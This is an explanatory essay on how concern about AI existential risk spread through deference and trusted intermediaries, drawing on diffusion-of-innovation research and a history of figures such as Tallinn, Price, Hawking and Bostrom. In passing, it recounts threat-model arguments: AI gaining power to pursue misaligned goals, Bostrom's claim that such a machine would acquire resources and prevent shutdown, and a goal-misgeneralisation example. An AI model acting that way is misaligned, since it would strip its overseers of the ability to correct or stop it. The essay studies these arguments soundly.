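# How concern about advanced AI spread through trusted people, and what that means for its reliability

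## What does it mean to accept a view on someone else's reputation?

Existential risk from AI is the possibility that advanced AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of human control over the future. The main worry is that people will build systems more capable than themselves and be unable to control them. AI Impacts, a research group, lays out the argument in premises: people will build AI systems that pursue goals on their own; nobody will work out how to make those goals compatible with human welfare; and the systems will be competent enough to gain the power to achieve them, leading to a future that people would not have chosen. Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing its goals in by hand, so what it learns can differ from what they intended. In a small example from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*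 (2026), researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Some experts think it implausible that failures like this could grow into a loss of control, while others think it likely enough to matter, as ASIS, an association of security professionals, noted in its summary of the same report.

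Most people with an opinion on the risk from advanced AI, whether worried or dismissive, have not worked through the premises. They took the view from someone they trust. AI Impacts lists ten arguments for the risk and, for most of them, names people who have discussed the argument favourably. The tenth argument is that experts, the people best placed to judge, often give the danger a substantial probability. A reader of the list can therefore be persuaded by the premises or by the names.

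### Deference, and the two beliefs a person can hold

Deference means adopting a belief, or moving towards it, because someone else holds it, without assessing their reasons. It comes in degrees. In *Deferring*, Cotton-Barratt (2022) describes a person choosing between two jobs whose friends all favour the one that person thinks is worse. The friends' opinion may change the decision, but only if the choice was already close. In another example, somebody notices that many clever people take AI risk seriously and thinks, "it sounds batshit to me, but I guess I'll look into it more". That person has deferred only on whether the subject is worth looking into.

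Cotton-Barratt also distinguishes deferring to someone about what is true from deferring to their authority. A civil servant who drafts an AI bill because the minister wants one is deferring to authority, and need not believe what the bill says. But people slide from one kind of deference to the other. After a year of writing as though the risk were real, or as though it were nonsense, the civil servant may well come to believe it.

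A patient who defers to a cardiologist about their heart relies on trust the cardiologist earned by treating hearts. If the patient also defers to the cardiologist about AI, reputation transfer has occurred, which means that trust a person or institution earned in one matter has extended to a claim they endorse in another. The cardiologist is then a trusted intermediary, a person or institution that passes on a view to an audience that trusts them more than it trusts the view's originators.

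We can see how far a person is deferring by separating two beliefs they can hold about the same question. Their independent impression is what they would believe from their own assessment of the evidence, which can include other people's reasons but not the fact that those people hold the view. Their all-things-considered view also gives weight to that fact. In *Independent impressions*, Aird (2021) gives a personal example. Aird finds it plausible that an inescapable dystopia is more likely than extinction, but knows that few people who study such risks agree, and leans towards their view when deciding what to work on. Aird still reports the independent impression from time to time, because a community whose members report only their all-things-considered views may end up with "overly certain and homogenous beliefs".

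For example, a woman might spend a weekend examining the premises and put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 1%, then raise it to 4% after learning that a colleague whose judgement she respects says 10%. If she tells a friend "4%" without explaining how she reached it, and the friend has already heard from the colleague, the friend will count the colleague's estimate twice.

According to the encyclopedia entry *Independent impression*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, suggested the term in a 2008 discussion on the blog *Overcoming Bias*. In practice, the line between the two beliefs is blurry. In 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked of a similar proposal whether something counts as an impression or a belief if one person has just looked it up in an encyclopedia and another vaguely remembers doing so years ago. Some of Aird's readers doubted that anyone can keep the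 two apart for long. The distinction is still useful if it doesn't have to be exact. Nobody has a purely independent impression of anything complicated, but most people can say whether they hold a view because of a reason they have examined or because of who else holds it.

### Originators, translators and endorsers

The people who spread a view play different roles. An originator makes the argument. A translator has to understand the argument well enough to restate it for a new audience. An endorser only adds their name in support.

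A translator's continued belief gives listeners a little evidence about the argument, because the translator had to work through all of it and might have found a flaw. An endorser's signature mostly shows that a respected person was willing to sign. One person can do both jobs, for example by explaining the premises in a lecture and later signing a letter that somebody else drafted.

Endorsers can be hard to spot from outside, because they usually give reasons when asked. In *The problem of graceful deference*, an AI risk researcher describes how this happens with another subject, the genetic engineering of children. Some people seem to oppose it because they know that others do. They are embarrassed to say so, so they offer an objection, and when that fails they offer another. The researcher thinks it is often right to follow society's judgement on a question one hasn't thought about. The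 harm comes from the made-up reasons, which make it look as though many people have thought the matter through and agreed.

### A minister, a physicist and one book

Suppose a science minister with no training in computing must decide whether to set up an office for AI safety. A physicist she has known for years, whose advice on a reactor turned out well, tells her that advanced AI could escape human control. The physicist heard this from a colleague at the same university, a careful computer scientist who works on databases. The computer scientist had read one book on the subject, found it convincing and given a talk about it to the physics department.

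| Person | Role | What they know about the risk | Why they believe in it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the book | Originator | The argument and the evidence behind it | Worked it out |
| Computer scientist | Translator | The argument as one book presents it | Found the book convincing |
| Physicist | Endorser | The outline of one talk | Trusts the computer scientist |
| Minister | Audience | That the physicist is worried | Trusts the physicist |

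The minister has one assessment, the author's, plus whatever checking the computer scientist did as she read it. The physicist added only a report about a colleague. To the minister, this looks like three assessments because the three people have different training and share the same worry.

In *Epistemic Dependence*, the philosopher John Hardwig (1985) argues that a layperson can rationally believe something without having any evidence for it, as long as they have good reason to think that someone else does. The layperson instead needs evidence that the other person has carried out the necessary inquiry and knows what they are talking about. One person can vouch for a second who vouches for a third, but the chain has to end with someone who holds the actual evidence.

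The minister's chain may pass that test if the author did the work, but it is weak in the middle, where the computer scientist and the physicist are trusted because of their reputations on other subjects. The physicist has excellent grounds for thinking that the computer scientist knows databases and reasons honestly, but much poorer grounds for thinking that she has studied AI risk closely enough to judge a book about it. The minister is in the same position with the physicist, whose good advice was about a reactor.

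As Cotton-Barratt observes, long chains also carry little information, and carry it slowly. The physicist will struggle to answer the minister's follow-up questions. If the author changes her mind in a second edition, it may take the minister a long time to find out.

An example from Barnett's *Belief Dependence* helps to show whether the physicist's word is worth anything. A student cheats in a logic exam by looking at the papers of three equally able classmates. Anna has one answer, and Beth and Chad have another. Two against one would normally be a good reason to side with Beth and Chad, but the student saw Chad copy from Beth, so his agreement seems to add nothing. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey, whose objection Barnett discusses, replies that a lot depends on how Chad copied. If he checked Beth's working, his agreement adds support for the answer. If he only satisfied himself that she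 was good at logic before copying, the student still learns that someone else rates Beth highly, which makes her answer slightly more likely to be right.

The physicist resembles this more careful Chad. The physicist has known the computer scientist for years, so the minister does learn that a sensible person thinks well of her. But this is only indirect evidence about AI, and more recommendations like it would soon add little. Ten more physicists who know her could confirm that she is careful, and the minister would still know hardly any more about AI.

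The computer scientist's agreement might be worth more, depending on how she read the book. Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a second believer adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first when the claim is true than when it is false. She could meet that condition by investigating on her own, or by listening to the first person's reasons, thinking of objections that person never considered, and finding that they fail. The computer scientist made something like a second, partial assessment if she argued with the book on every page, but not if she simply enjoyed it. The minister cannot tell from the physicist's account how the computer scientist read the book, and that would be the most useful thing for the minister to ask.

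### Why nobody can avoid deferring

The minister might be able to study one question herself without trusting anybody, but this fails as a general policy. Hardwig's best illustration comes from physics, where one might expect people to check things for themselves. He looked at a 1983 paper with 99 authors that reported measurements of short-lived particles. Building and improving the equipment took about 50 person-years, and collecting the data took perhaps 50 more. One of the groups that analysed the results then spent about 60 person-years on roughly a third of them and found 47 events of the kind the team was looking for. Many of the authors could not have said how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper. If physicists must take much of their own paper on trust, a minister with a department to run has no hope of doing better across everything she needs to believe.

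Hardwig concludes from this that a rational layperson will usually defer to experts where they exist, and should not even read up on an illness and then attempt a diagnosis. He allows that a layperson may refuse to defer after finding that the expert has an interest in the outcome, is acting in bad faith or is bowing to pressure from colleagues. He also concedes that when experts disagree, the layperson has no method for choosing between them and must either suspend judgement or believe on non-rational grounds.

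That concession covers most of the debate about AI risk, where qualified people disagree about nearly every premise. So Hardwig's argument shows that the minister must defer to experts on most things, but not which experts to believe on this question. Goldman is more hopeful. He argues that a novice can judge between two rival experts by watching how each handles the other's objections, counting how many other experts agree with each, and checking their credentials, conflicts of interest, and past predictions that anyone can now verify. He thinks past predictions may be the best guide, and gives the example of an eclipse over Santa Fe in 2130. Only specialists can forecast it today, but on the day anyone there will be able to see whether they were right. This method works badly for loss of control over AI, because a government that waited to see whether the prediction came true would be too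 late to act.

An easier alternative to all of these checks is to trust whoever other people already trust. *Dangers of deference*, an essay from 2022, warns that such deference reinforces itself. Once the minister has quoted the physicist in a speech, the physicist looks like an authority on AI, and the next politician who needs an adviser has a better reason to call the physicist than the minister had.

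### Where a belief came from, and whether it is true

Suppose a journalist traces the minister's opinion back to the one book and publishes the whole chain. The story would embarrass the minister, but it wouldn't show whether she is right about AI. Whether people can reliably set the goals of very capable systems depends on the systems and on what engineers know how to do. Rejecting a belief merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy. A respectable origin doesn't prove a belief true either. Hardwig grants that a layperson can choose an expert carefully, have good reasons for a belief, and still be wrong, because even the best experts of the day may be wrong.

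The journalist's discovery should change how much the minister's opinion counts when other people tally opinions. Goldman describes two similar, if unflattering, cases. A guru's followers believe whatever the guru believes, so a thousand of them provide no more evidence than the guru alone. A rumour is no more credible on the fourth hearing than on the first if all four speakers got it from the same place. Counting opinions can even favour the wrong side. If creationists came to outnumber evolutionary scientists, Goldman would still not tell a novice to side with them, because he assumes that creationists depend more heavily on their opinion leaders.

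Scientists do better on this test because they routinely criticise one another, and Goldman thinks they may deserve a presumption of partial independence. But he does not treat independence as the default, even for experts who have never influenced each other directly, because people in one field often share an earlier influence. If ministers in five more countries become concerned about AI after talking to the same physicist, six governments will be worried on the basis of about one independent assessment. Statisticians can estimate the difference between those two numbers when they know who listened to whom.

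The finance minister is sure that the danger from advanced AI is science fiction, and his certainty deserves the same discount as her worry. He heard this from an economist, who heard it from a robotics engineer, who had read one scathing review of the same book.

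## What is known about how new ideas spread between people?

The minister and her physicist are fictional, but researchers have studied real chains of this kind since the 1940s. They have mostly tracked products such as seeds, drugs and phone software, because purchases leave dated records, which changes of mind usually don't. The early studies suggested that personal influence was very strong. Later researchers examined similar data, and in one famous case the same data, and found that much of the apparent influence had another explanation. The same problem applies to any claim that concern about AI passed from person to person.

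### Corn, neighbours and opinion leaders

Hybrid corn left the experimental stage in about 1927, and a little over ten years later almost every farmer in Iowa was planting it, according to Ryan and Gross's *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*. Bryce Ryan, a sociologist at Iowa State, wanted to know how this had happened so fast. In 1942 he drew up a survey and assigned an assistant, Neal Gross, to interview 300 farmers in Scranton and Grand Junction, according to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*.

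Few farmers adopted the seed in the first years, most adopted it in a rush in the middle years, and the rest followed slowly. A graph of new adopters per year looks like a bell, and a graph of the running total looks like a stretched S. The farmers usually first heard about the seed from a salesman, but it was mainly their neighbours who persuaded them to try it. Ryan and Gross relied only on the farmers' memories, some more than ten years old, so the split between salesmen and neighbours is approximate.

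Living History Farm's *Diffusion of Information* describes how Everett Rogers built a general theory on studies like this one in a 1962 book. He sorted adopters by when they adopted: innovators (the first 2.5%), early adopters (the next 13.5%), the early majority and the late majority (34% each), and laggards (the last 16%). These labels don't explain why people adopted when they did.

Rogers linked the speed of an innovation's adoption to five attributes that people see in it, which TheoryHub's *Diffusion of Innovations* defines. The table below applies them to concern about AI and, for comparison, to the antibiotic tetracycline. The tetracycline entries draw on *Medical Innovation Revisited* (Van den Bulte and Lilien, 2001). The scores for AI are rough judgements, since nobody has measured them.

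| Attribute | Meaning | Tetracycline, for a doctor in 1954 | Concern about AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative advantage | It seems better than what it replaces | Fewer side effects than rival drugs, at the same price | Very valuable if the danger is real, but the person who takes it up gains little they can point to |
| Compatibility | It fits people's values, experience and needs | Doctors already liked antibiotics and the firms that made them | Fits old fears about technology, clashes with daily use of AI as a helpful tool |
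| Complexity | It seems hard to understand or use | One more drug in a familiar family | The slogan is simple, the full set of premises is not |
| Trialability | People can try it on a small scale | A doctor could try it on one patient | People can read a book or fund a small project, but cannot safely try out a loss of control |
| Observability | People can see the results | The patient soon improved or didn't | Small failures are visible, but the main prediction is not testable in time |

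Concern about AI and dismissal of it both score poorly on the last two attributes. People can't test either view on a small scale, and another year without a disaster is weak evidence about systems that nobody has built yet. When people can't see for themselves whether a choice was right, they have more reason to look at what others chose.

In 1955 Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld proposed that ideas spread in a "two-step flow", from the media to a minority of opinion leaders, who pass them on to the people around them. Earlier theorists had thought the media influenced each person separately. Watts and Dodds (2007), in *Influentials, Networks, and Public Opinion Formation*, point out that opinion leaders in this sense are informed, respected or well-connected people who influence others they know, not newspaper columnists, heads of organisations or celebrities such as Oprah Winfrey. A famous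 scientist who warns about AI on television is therefore part of the media step, but may also be an opinion leader among colleagues.

Two steps are also too few to describe how some recommendations spread. Watts and Dodds cite a 1987 study by Brown and Reingen in which 38% of recommendation chains involved at least four people, as the minister's chain did.

### An equation for the S-curve

Bass (1969), in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables*, turned the idea of imitation into a short equation:

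f(t) / (1 − F(t)) = p + qF(t)

F(t) is the share of all eventual adopters who have adopted by time t, so 1 − F(t) is the share who have not. f(t) is the rate of adoption at that moment. Dividing f(t) by 1 − F(t) gives the chance that a person who has not yet adopted will do so now. On the right, p is the part of that chance that does not depend on other adopters, and q sets how much the chance rises as more people adopt. Bass described the two parts as innovation and imitation.

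Take 1,000 people who will all adopt an idea in the end, and set p at 0.02 and q at 0.4. (The values are illustrative.) In the first period nobody has adopted, so the chance is 2% and 20 people adopt. In the second period the chance is 0.02 + 0.4 × 0.02, or 2.8%, and 2.8% of the remaining 980 people is 27. The same calculation, repeated, gives these results:

| Period | Adopters at the start | Chance for each remaining person | New adopters |
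|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.0% | 20 |
| 2 | 20 | 2.8% | 27 |
| 3 | 47 | 3.9% | 37 |
| 6 | 198 | 9.9% | 79 |
| 9 | 478 | 21.1% | 110 |
| 12 | 784 | 33.4% | 72 |

New adoptions peak in the ninth period. After that, each remaining person's chance of adopting keeps rising, but fewer people remain. By the end of the ninth period, 588 people have adopted. If nobody imitated anyone (q = 0), the total by then would be only 166.

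Bass tested the model on eleven consumer durables and predicted the size and timing of their sales peaks well. According to *Diffusion of New Products*, a review of later work, the pattern has since recurred across many products and countries. But a good fit doesn't prove that people imitated one another. The equation can also fit when something else speeds up adoption as adopters accumulate, such as an advertising campaign that grows at the same time.

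An S-curve can appear even when people don't influence each other. Van den Bulte and Lilien give the example of a product whose price falls steadily, in a population where the highest price each person would pay follows a bell curve. Growing evidence about AI could have the same effect as the falling price. If AI systems improved steadily and the point at which each person would start to worry followed a bell curve, the number of worried people would follow an S-curve even if they never talked to each other.

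### The doctors and the drug company

The most famous evidence for person-to-person spread came from four small cities in Illinois, where James Coleman, Elihu Katz and Herbert Menzel studied how doctors took up tetracycline after its launch in November 1953. Their team interviewed 228 doctors and asked each to name up to three colleagues they discussed medicine with and up to three they went to for advice. The team also searched prescription records for 125 general practitioners to find out when each first used the drug, and found that 87% had done so within 17 months. The resulting book, *Medical Innovation* (1966), became a standard source for the claim that new practices spread through social networks, and other researchers used its data for decades to test their own theories.

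Doubts about the study emerged slowly. Burt (1987) reanalysed the data in *Social Contagion and Innovation* and concluded that contagion, the researchers' term for influence between contacts, was not the dominant factor. Van den Bulte and Lilien then examined what else had happened during those 17 months. Lederle, the first company to sell the drug, had budgeted for 105 mailings to every doctor in the United States in the first year. It also advertised in most of the journals that doctors read. Its salesmen visited constantly, and one recalled that "we swamped them with Achromycin", Lederle's brand name for the drug.

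*Medical Innovation* had left this campaign out of its analysis, even though the project had started as a study of advertising. The drug company Pfizer wanted to know whether to keep advertising in a medical journal, and the sociologists turned its question into one about networks. Coleman said much later that he had never seen the four cities.

Van den Bulte and Lilien estimated each doctor's chance of starting to prescribe the drug in a given month. They used four measures of a doctor's exposure to colleagues who already prescribed it. When they left out advertising, colleagues had a statistically significant effect on all four measures, and the odds of adopting were two to three times as high for a doctor with the most exposure as for one with none. When they added the number of advertising pages in three medical magazines, the effect of colleagues was no longer significant on any measure.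 Lederle's advertising had a strong effect whichever measure they used.

This undermines the original evidence for contagion, but it doesn't prove that the doctors ignored one another. Lederle's advertising built up over the same months in which more and more colleagues adopted, and the correlation between the two was between 0.68 and 0.80, so their effects are hard to separate. Van den Bulte and Lilien also acknowledge that their model treats adoption as a single step. If advertising made doctors aware of the drug and colleagues helped to persuade them, the model could fail to detect the colleagues' smaller contribution. The doctors' own accounts suggest something like this. Salesmen were the first source of information for 52% of them but the last source before adopting for only 5%, while the share naming colleagues rose from 10% to 28%. The corn farmers had described a similar pattern.

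Tetracycline was also an easy choice. In *Opinion Leadership and Social Contagion in New Product Diffusion*, Iyengar, Van den Bulte and Valente (2011) studied a harder one, whether to prescribe a drug for a chronic viral infection that can be fatal. Doctors couldn't tell quickly whether the drug worked, and a director at the National Institutes of Health had urged restraint until there was more long-term evidence. The researchers asked doctors in San Francisco, Los Angeles and New York whom they consulted, and obtained monthly records of the doctors' prescriptions and of every sales call they received. Only 35% of the doctors adopted the drug within 17 months.

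This time an effect of colleagues remained after the researchers accounted for sales calls and for anything that affected all the doctors in a given month. It appeared only when they weighted each colleague by how much of the drug that colleague was prescribing, and having a colleague who had merely tried the drug made no detectable difference. Doctors who thought of themselves as opinion leaders responded less to their peers, and doctors' ratings of their own leadership correlated only weakly (0.32) with how often other doctors named them.

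*The Role of Targeted Communication and Contagion in Product Adoption*, a study of doctors in Manhattan, also found that both marketing and contagion affected adoption. It estimated the "social multiplier", roughly the extra effect marketing has when doctors influence one another, at about 11%.

Concern about AI looks more like the risky antiviral than like tetracycline, because the stakes are high and the results are slow to appear. So it is reasonable to expect peers to influence what people decide about it. The Illinois study is a reason not to assume that they did in any particular case.

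### When one contact is enough, and when it isn't

A person's close friends tend to know each other, so they often hear the same things. An acquaintance moves in other circles and can bring news from them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter argued in 1973 that such weak ties are therefore especially good at spreading things through a society. The argument works well for anything that can spread through a single contact, such as a disease or gossip.

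*The Spread of Behavior in an Online Social Network Experiment* (Centola, 2010) tested how the structure of a network affects the spread of behaviour. Centola recruited 1,528 people from health websites and gave each of them anonymous "health buddies", whose activities they heard about by email. He ran six trials, each comparing two networks, and assigned people to the networks at random. In one network, a person's buddies were also linked to one another, as close friends usually are. In the other, Centola rewired the links at random so that they reached distant parts of the network. Everyone within a trial had the same number of buddies, either six or eight.

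Each run began with messages from one randomly chosen position in the network, inviting its neighbours to join a health forum open only to people in the experiment. Whenever someone joined, their neighbours received invitations too. After three weeks, an average of 53.77% of people in the clustered networks had joined, compared with 38.26% in the random ones. Joining also spread more than four times as fast in the clustered networks.

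The reason seems to be repetition. People were significantly more likely to join after a second invitation than after one, and a third raised the chance again, though by less. Repeated invitations also made those who joined more likely to return to the forum. Fewer than 15% of those who joined after one invitation ever came back, compared with more than 30% after two and 40% after three.

Because Centola decided who was connected to whom, neither friendship between similar people nor advertising can explain the result. This control required an artificial setting. Joining a forum takes almost no effort, and the buddies could not talk to each other or learn who the others were. Centola expected more demanding behaviour to need even more reinforcement, but the experiment didn't test that.

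If belief works the same way, hearing that some people worry about AI may take only one acquaintance, while changing career over it may take several friends. Those friends will often have persuaded one another, in which case they add more encouragement than evidence. An information cascade is an extreme case, in which people copy earlier choices and stop adding evidence of their own.

### Do a few influential people start it all?

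Histories of an idea tend to focus on its famous supporters. Watts and Dodds used computer simulations to test whether unusually influential people are needed for an idea to spread. They defined these influentials as the 10% of people with the most direct influence. In each simulated population of 10,000, a person adopted the idea once a large enough fraction of the people who influenced them had done so. Watts and Dodds made one person at a time the first adopter and counted how many others followed.

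In a typical simulation, each person influenced three others on average and an influential influenced about six, but the cascades that influentials started were barely larger than anyone else's. Cascade size depended much more on whether the network had enough people who would adopt an idea after just one of their contacts had, and whether those people were connected to one another. Almost anyone could start a large cascade under those conditions, but nobody could without them. Science News' *The Power of Being Influenced* reports that Dodds compares this to a forest fire. The comparison is a good one because a match does little in a wet forest.

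Watts and Dodds found exceptions when they modelled populations in which a few people had enormous influence. When conditions were only just good enough for large cascades, these influentials could set off cascades more than ten times the average size, although they directly influenced only about six times as many people as the average person did. Even so, their cascades were smaller on average than those that ordinary people started in the more equal populations.

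Iyengar and colleagues note that the simulations show what is possible and are not evidence about real people. The simulations also leave out media influence, and most people would hear a famous scientist's warning through the media. They still give us reason to consider the audience as well as the speaker. If a celebrated researcher's warning about AI gets a huge response, the researcher's fame may explain it, or many people may have been ready to worry and would have responded to someone less well known.

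### Friends who were alike to begin with

People tend to make friends with people like themselves, which sociologists call homophily. Two friends may therefore take up the same idea at about the same time without either influencing the other. Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan (2009), in *Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks*, tried to measure how often this happens. They followed the spread of Yahoo! Go, a mobile phone service, among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for about five months after the service launched in July 2007.

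At first, the service seemed to spread from person to person. The percentage of adopters was five times as high among adopters' contacts as among non-adopters' contacts. Friends were also much more likely to adopt within two days of each other than chance would predict.

Aral and colleagues then matched each user who had an adopting friend with one who had none but was just as likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics, including age, location, phone use and the kinds of pages people read. In the first two-week comparison, users with an adopting friend had seemed nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen people, but they were about three times as likely to adopt as their matches. Overall, the older methods had overstated influence by 300–700%. Among people with an adopting friend, homophily accounted for more than half of the adoptions, and influence could explain at most the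 remaining 49.8%.

Influence may well have explained less, because friends could have seen the same advertisements or resembled each other in some way that Yahoo hadn't recorded. Its effect was also most exaggerated near the start, because the earliest adopters were especially similar to their adopting friends. Studies of the first few people to take up an unusual idea are likely to have the same problem.

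Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, prove that better data of the same kind generally won't show whether one person influenced another. Their example is a boy named Ian who jumps off a bridge after his friend Joey. Joey may have inspired him. Or they may have become friends because they both love roller coasters, and both jumped for the thrill. Or the bridge may have been collapsing, and both jumped to escape.

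The proof follows the roller-coaster case. Joey's jump is a clue to how much he likes thrills and, since friends tend to be alike, to how much Ian does. Ian's taste for thrills helps predict whether he will jump, so Joey's behaviour predicts Ian's even if Ian never noticed it. A researcher who cannot measure the shared taste cannot distinguish its effect from influence without making strong assumptions. Shalizi and Thomas note that some of what looks like influence in the Yahoo study may also be due to hidden similarity.

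Stopping Joey from jumping would settle whether Ian jumps because of him, since Ian would then stay on the bridge only if he was following Joey's example. Historians can't run that experiment, but they can look for evidence of what would probably have happened without the first person.

### Four explanations to check

Suppose twelve members of the physicist's department sign an open letter about the dangers of AI in the same month, a few weeks after the computer scientist's talk. The talk may have persuaded them, but the research on corn, drugs and phones suggests three other explanations to check first.

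| Explanation | What might have happened | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | The talk changed their minds, or colleagues who had signed persuaded the rest | They had shown no such worry before, they can say what moved them, and similar colleagues who missed the talk did not sign |
| Similarity | They had all worried about dangerous technology for years, which is partly why they were friends | Their earlier writing expresses the worry, and like-minded physicists elsewhere signed without hearing the talk |
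| Common cause | A new AI system solved problems that they had thought were beyond it, and each drew the same conclusion | People with no connection to the department, and with varied earlier views, changed their minds in the same weeks |
| Paid promotion | A foundation or company paid for the talk and for staff to collect signatures | Grants and budgets exist, and signatures came in where and when the sponsor spent money |

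A common cause and paid promotion can look the same on a graph, because both reach many unconnected people at once. Van den Bulte and Lilien quote Max Weber's example of a common cause, a crowd putting up umbrellas when it starts to rain. Lederle's campaign also reached many Illinois doctors at once, but the company decided what they would hear. Only a record of who paid for what can distinguish the two. Payment doesn't make a message false, and the same check should apply to a company that pays to have the danger of AI dismissed.

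Several explanations may hold at once, so it helps to ask each signatory both how they first heard of the danger and what convinced them. Salesmen told the corn farmers about the new seed, but neighbours persuaded them to plant it, and a single question would have missed one of these influences. Asking what convinced the signatories may also show who followed the argument and who deferred to a colleague.

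Dates also help. If six of the twelve had written about the danger before the talk, the talk can't have given those six the idea, though it may have prompted them to sign. If the records fit two explanations equally well, a case history should report both. For decades, many readers of the tetracycline study concluded that doctors had influenced one another, because nobody had counted the advertisements.

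## How did concern about AI reach scientists and funders before 2023?

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine that could design better machines could set off an "intelligence explosion" and leave human ability far behind. Few people took this seriously as a danger until Eliezer Yudkowsky, who taught himself about AI, began writing about it around the turn of the century. In 2000 he co-founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, which became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. By 2016 a Nobel laureate in physics, a co-author of the leading AI textbook and a large American foundation had all taken up some version of the concern. Several people involved have described how this happened.

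### Jaan Tallinn reads Yudkowsky

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer, helped build Skype and sold his shares after eBay bought the company. In 2007 he came across an online essay in which Yudkowsky predicted that human civilisation would end in less than thirty years. According to Popular Science's *Can AI escape our control and destroy us?*, Tallinn then wrote a program to collect Yudkowsky's other writing, more than 1,000 articles and posts, and spent most of a year reading it on his phone before emailing him. They talked for four hours at a Panera Bread in Millbrae, California. Tallinn gave the Institute $5,000 afterwards, and more than $600,000 in later years.

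In Effective Altruism Global's *Jaan Tallinn fireside chat* (2018), Tallinn said that Good's idea, as Yudkowsky explained it, had persuaded him. The idea is that an AI that can improve its own design gets better at improving it, and people might no longer be able to turn it off. Tallinn looks for bugs in an argument as he would in a computer program, and if he can't find one, he gives the conclusion some probability.

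Yudkowsky had no academic post, and Tallinn says the argument itself persuaded him, after he studied it for most of a year before contacting Yudkowsky. This is the clearest case in this history of an argument persuading someone on its merits, although Tallinn spent that year reading mostly one author. He also says programming taught him humility, because he would feel sure his code was right, then run it and watch it fail. Nobody can test an argument about future AI that way, so even a very careful reader could miss an error in it.

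Tallinn then set out to lend the argument his reputation. His career had given him what he calls a "brand", and he attached it to claims that he believed but that people ignored when they came from "weird people at the Singularity Institute". Historians usually have to infer this kind of reputation transfer, but Tallinn himself has described it as a strategy.

### A taxi in Copenhagen

In the summer of 2011, Tallinn shared a taxi with Huw Price, a philosopher about to take up a chair at Cambridge. In *Cambridge, Cabs and Copenhagen*, Price (2013) recalls Tallinn saying he thought he was as likely to die in an AI-related accident as of heart disease or cancer. Price already knew about the idea of an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, let alone somebody with "their feet so firmly on the ground" in the software business.

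Tallinn has since cited Price as proof that the brand works, saying that Price explicitly gave Tallinn's practical reputation as his reason for taking such risks seriously. Price's own account gives that reputation a little less weight. He was intrigued and impressed, and then he worked out his own case. He argued that humans owe their dominance to their intelligence, which is a product of biological accidents such as the need for a head to fit through a birth canal. He thought technology would probably get around those limits, and he saw no good grounds for confidence that people would come through the change in reasonable shape. He also said he had not seen a strong case for being as pessimistic as Tallinn was in the taxi. So Tallinn's reputation persuaded Price to look at the question, but Price reached his conclusion partly through his own reasoning.

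Price decided to act as "a kind of catalyst" between Tallinn and Martin Rees, a cosmologist and former president of the Royal Society. As io9 recounts, Rees had already published a book in 2003 giving humanity about a 50% chance of surviving the century, though he worried most about biotechnology. In 2012 the three men founded what became the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Tallinn contributed close to $200,000. When Price took Tallinn to dinner at Trinity College, Price's colleagues queued to shake Tallinn's hand and thank him for keeping them in touch with their grandchildren.

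The centre's researchers also study climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases. Tallinn told Popular Science that these subjects were "gateway drugs" that would bring in people who might then stay for AI. An academic's association with the centre is therefore weak evidence of their views on AI. Price met a Cambridge zoologist who was very worried about designer bacteria and found the danger from AI far-fetched by comparison.

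### The physicists

Tallinn was also one of the five founders of the Future of Life Institute, which Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has led since its launch in May 2014. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) lists the people who joined Tallinn on stage at the launch. They included two geneticists, a researcher on the economics of technology, the actor Alan Alda and the physicist Frank Wilczek, who had won a Nobel Prize for his work on the strong nuclear force (Future of Life Institute, 2014). The panelists were distinguished almost entirely for work in fields other than AI.

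A few weeks earlier, Tegmark and Wilczek had published a newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and the AI scientist Stuart Russell. They warned that creating AI might be the biggest event in human history and also the last, unless people learned to avoid the risks. In December Hawking told the BBC that full AI could end the human race, and newspapers around the world reported it. Hawking was famous for his work on black holes and had done no research on AI, so his influence here was a case of reputation transfer. But Russell, his co-author on the earlier article, did know the field, so the warning had more expertise behind it than the headlines suggested.

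It is much harder to say who persuaded Hawking. In his warnings, he gave reasons for concern but didn't describe how he became concerned. He was at Cambridge and advised the new centre there, but he could already have been worried about AI for years and joined people who agreed with him.

The physicists and their friends went on to recommend one another's work. When Tegmark published *Life 3.0*, a popular book about AI, in 2017, CSER's page on the book carried praise from Rees and Tallinn, and the Future of Life Institute's page (2017) quoted Elon Musk and Hawking. A bookshop customer would not have known how these four eminent people were connected to Tegmark and to one another. Rees had founded CSER with Tallinn, Tallinn had founded the Future of Life Institute with Tegmark, Musk had given that institute $10 million, and Hawking had written an article with Tegmark.

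### An Oxford philosopher makes the same case

In July 2014 Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, published *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine could be extremely capable and have almost any goal, including a pointless one such as making paper clips. Whatever the goal, the machine would have reason to acquire resources and to prevent anyone from switching it off, because both would help it succeed. If it became capable enough before its designers knew how to give it the right goal, they might not get a second attempt.

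Holden Karnofsky, a funder whose change of mind is the best documented in this history, skimmed the book before it came out. In his 2016 account for Open Philanthropy, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he says its message seemed very similar to what Yudkowsky's institute had been arguing without much success, but clearer and more careful. He expected AI researchers to ignore the book or pan it, but it received a great deal of praise.

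This comes close to a natural experiment on the effect of reputation, because the argument had hardly changed, but its author was now an Oxford professor and its publisher was Oxford University Press. However, the book's success isn't strong evidence that reputation mattered more than argument, since both the writing and AI itself had improved since 2007. Neural networks had begun winning image-recognition contests in 2012, and Google had bought the AI company DeepMind a few months before the book appeared, which gave readers in 2014 more reason to take the argument seriously.

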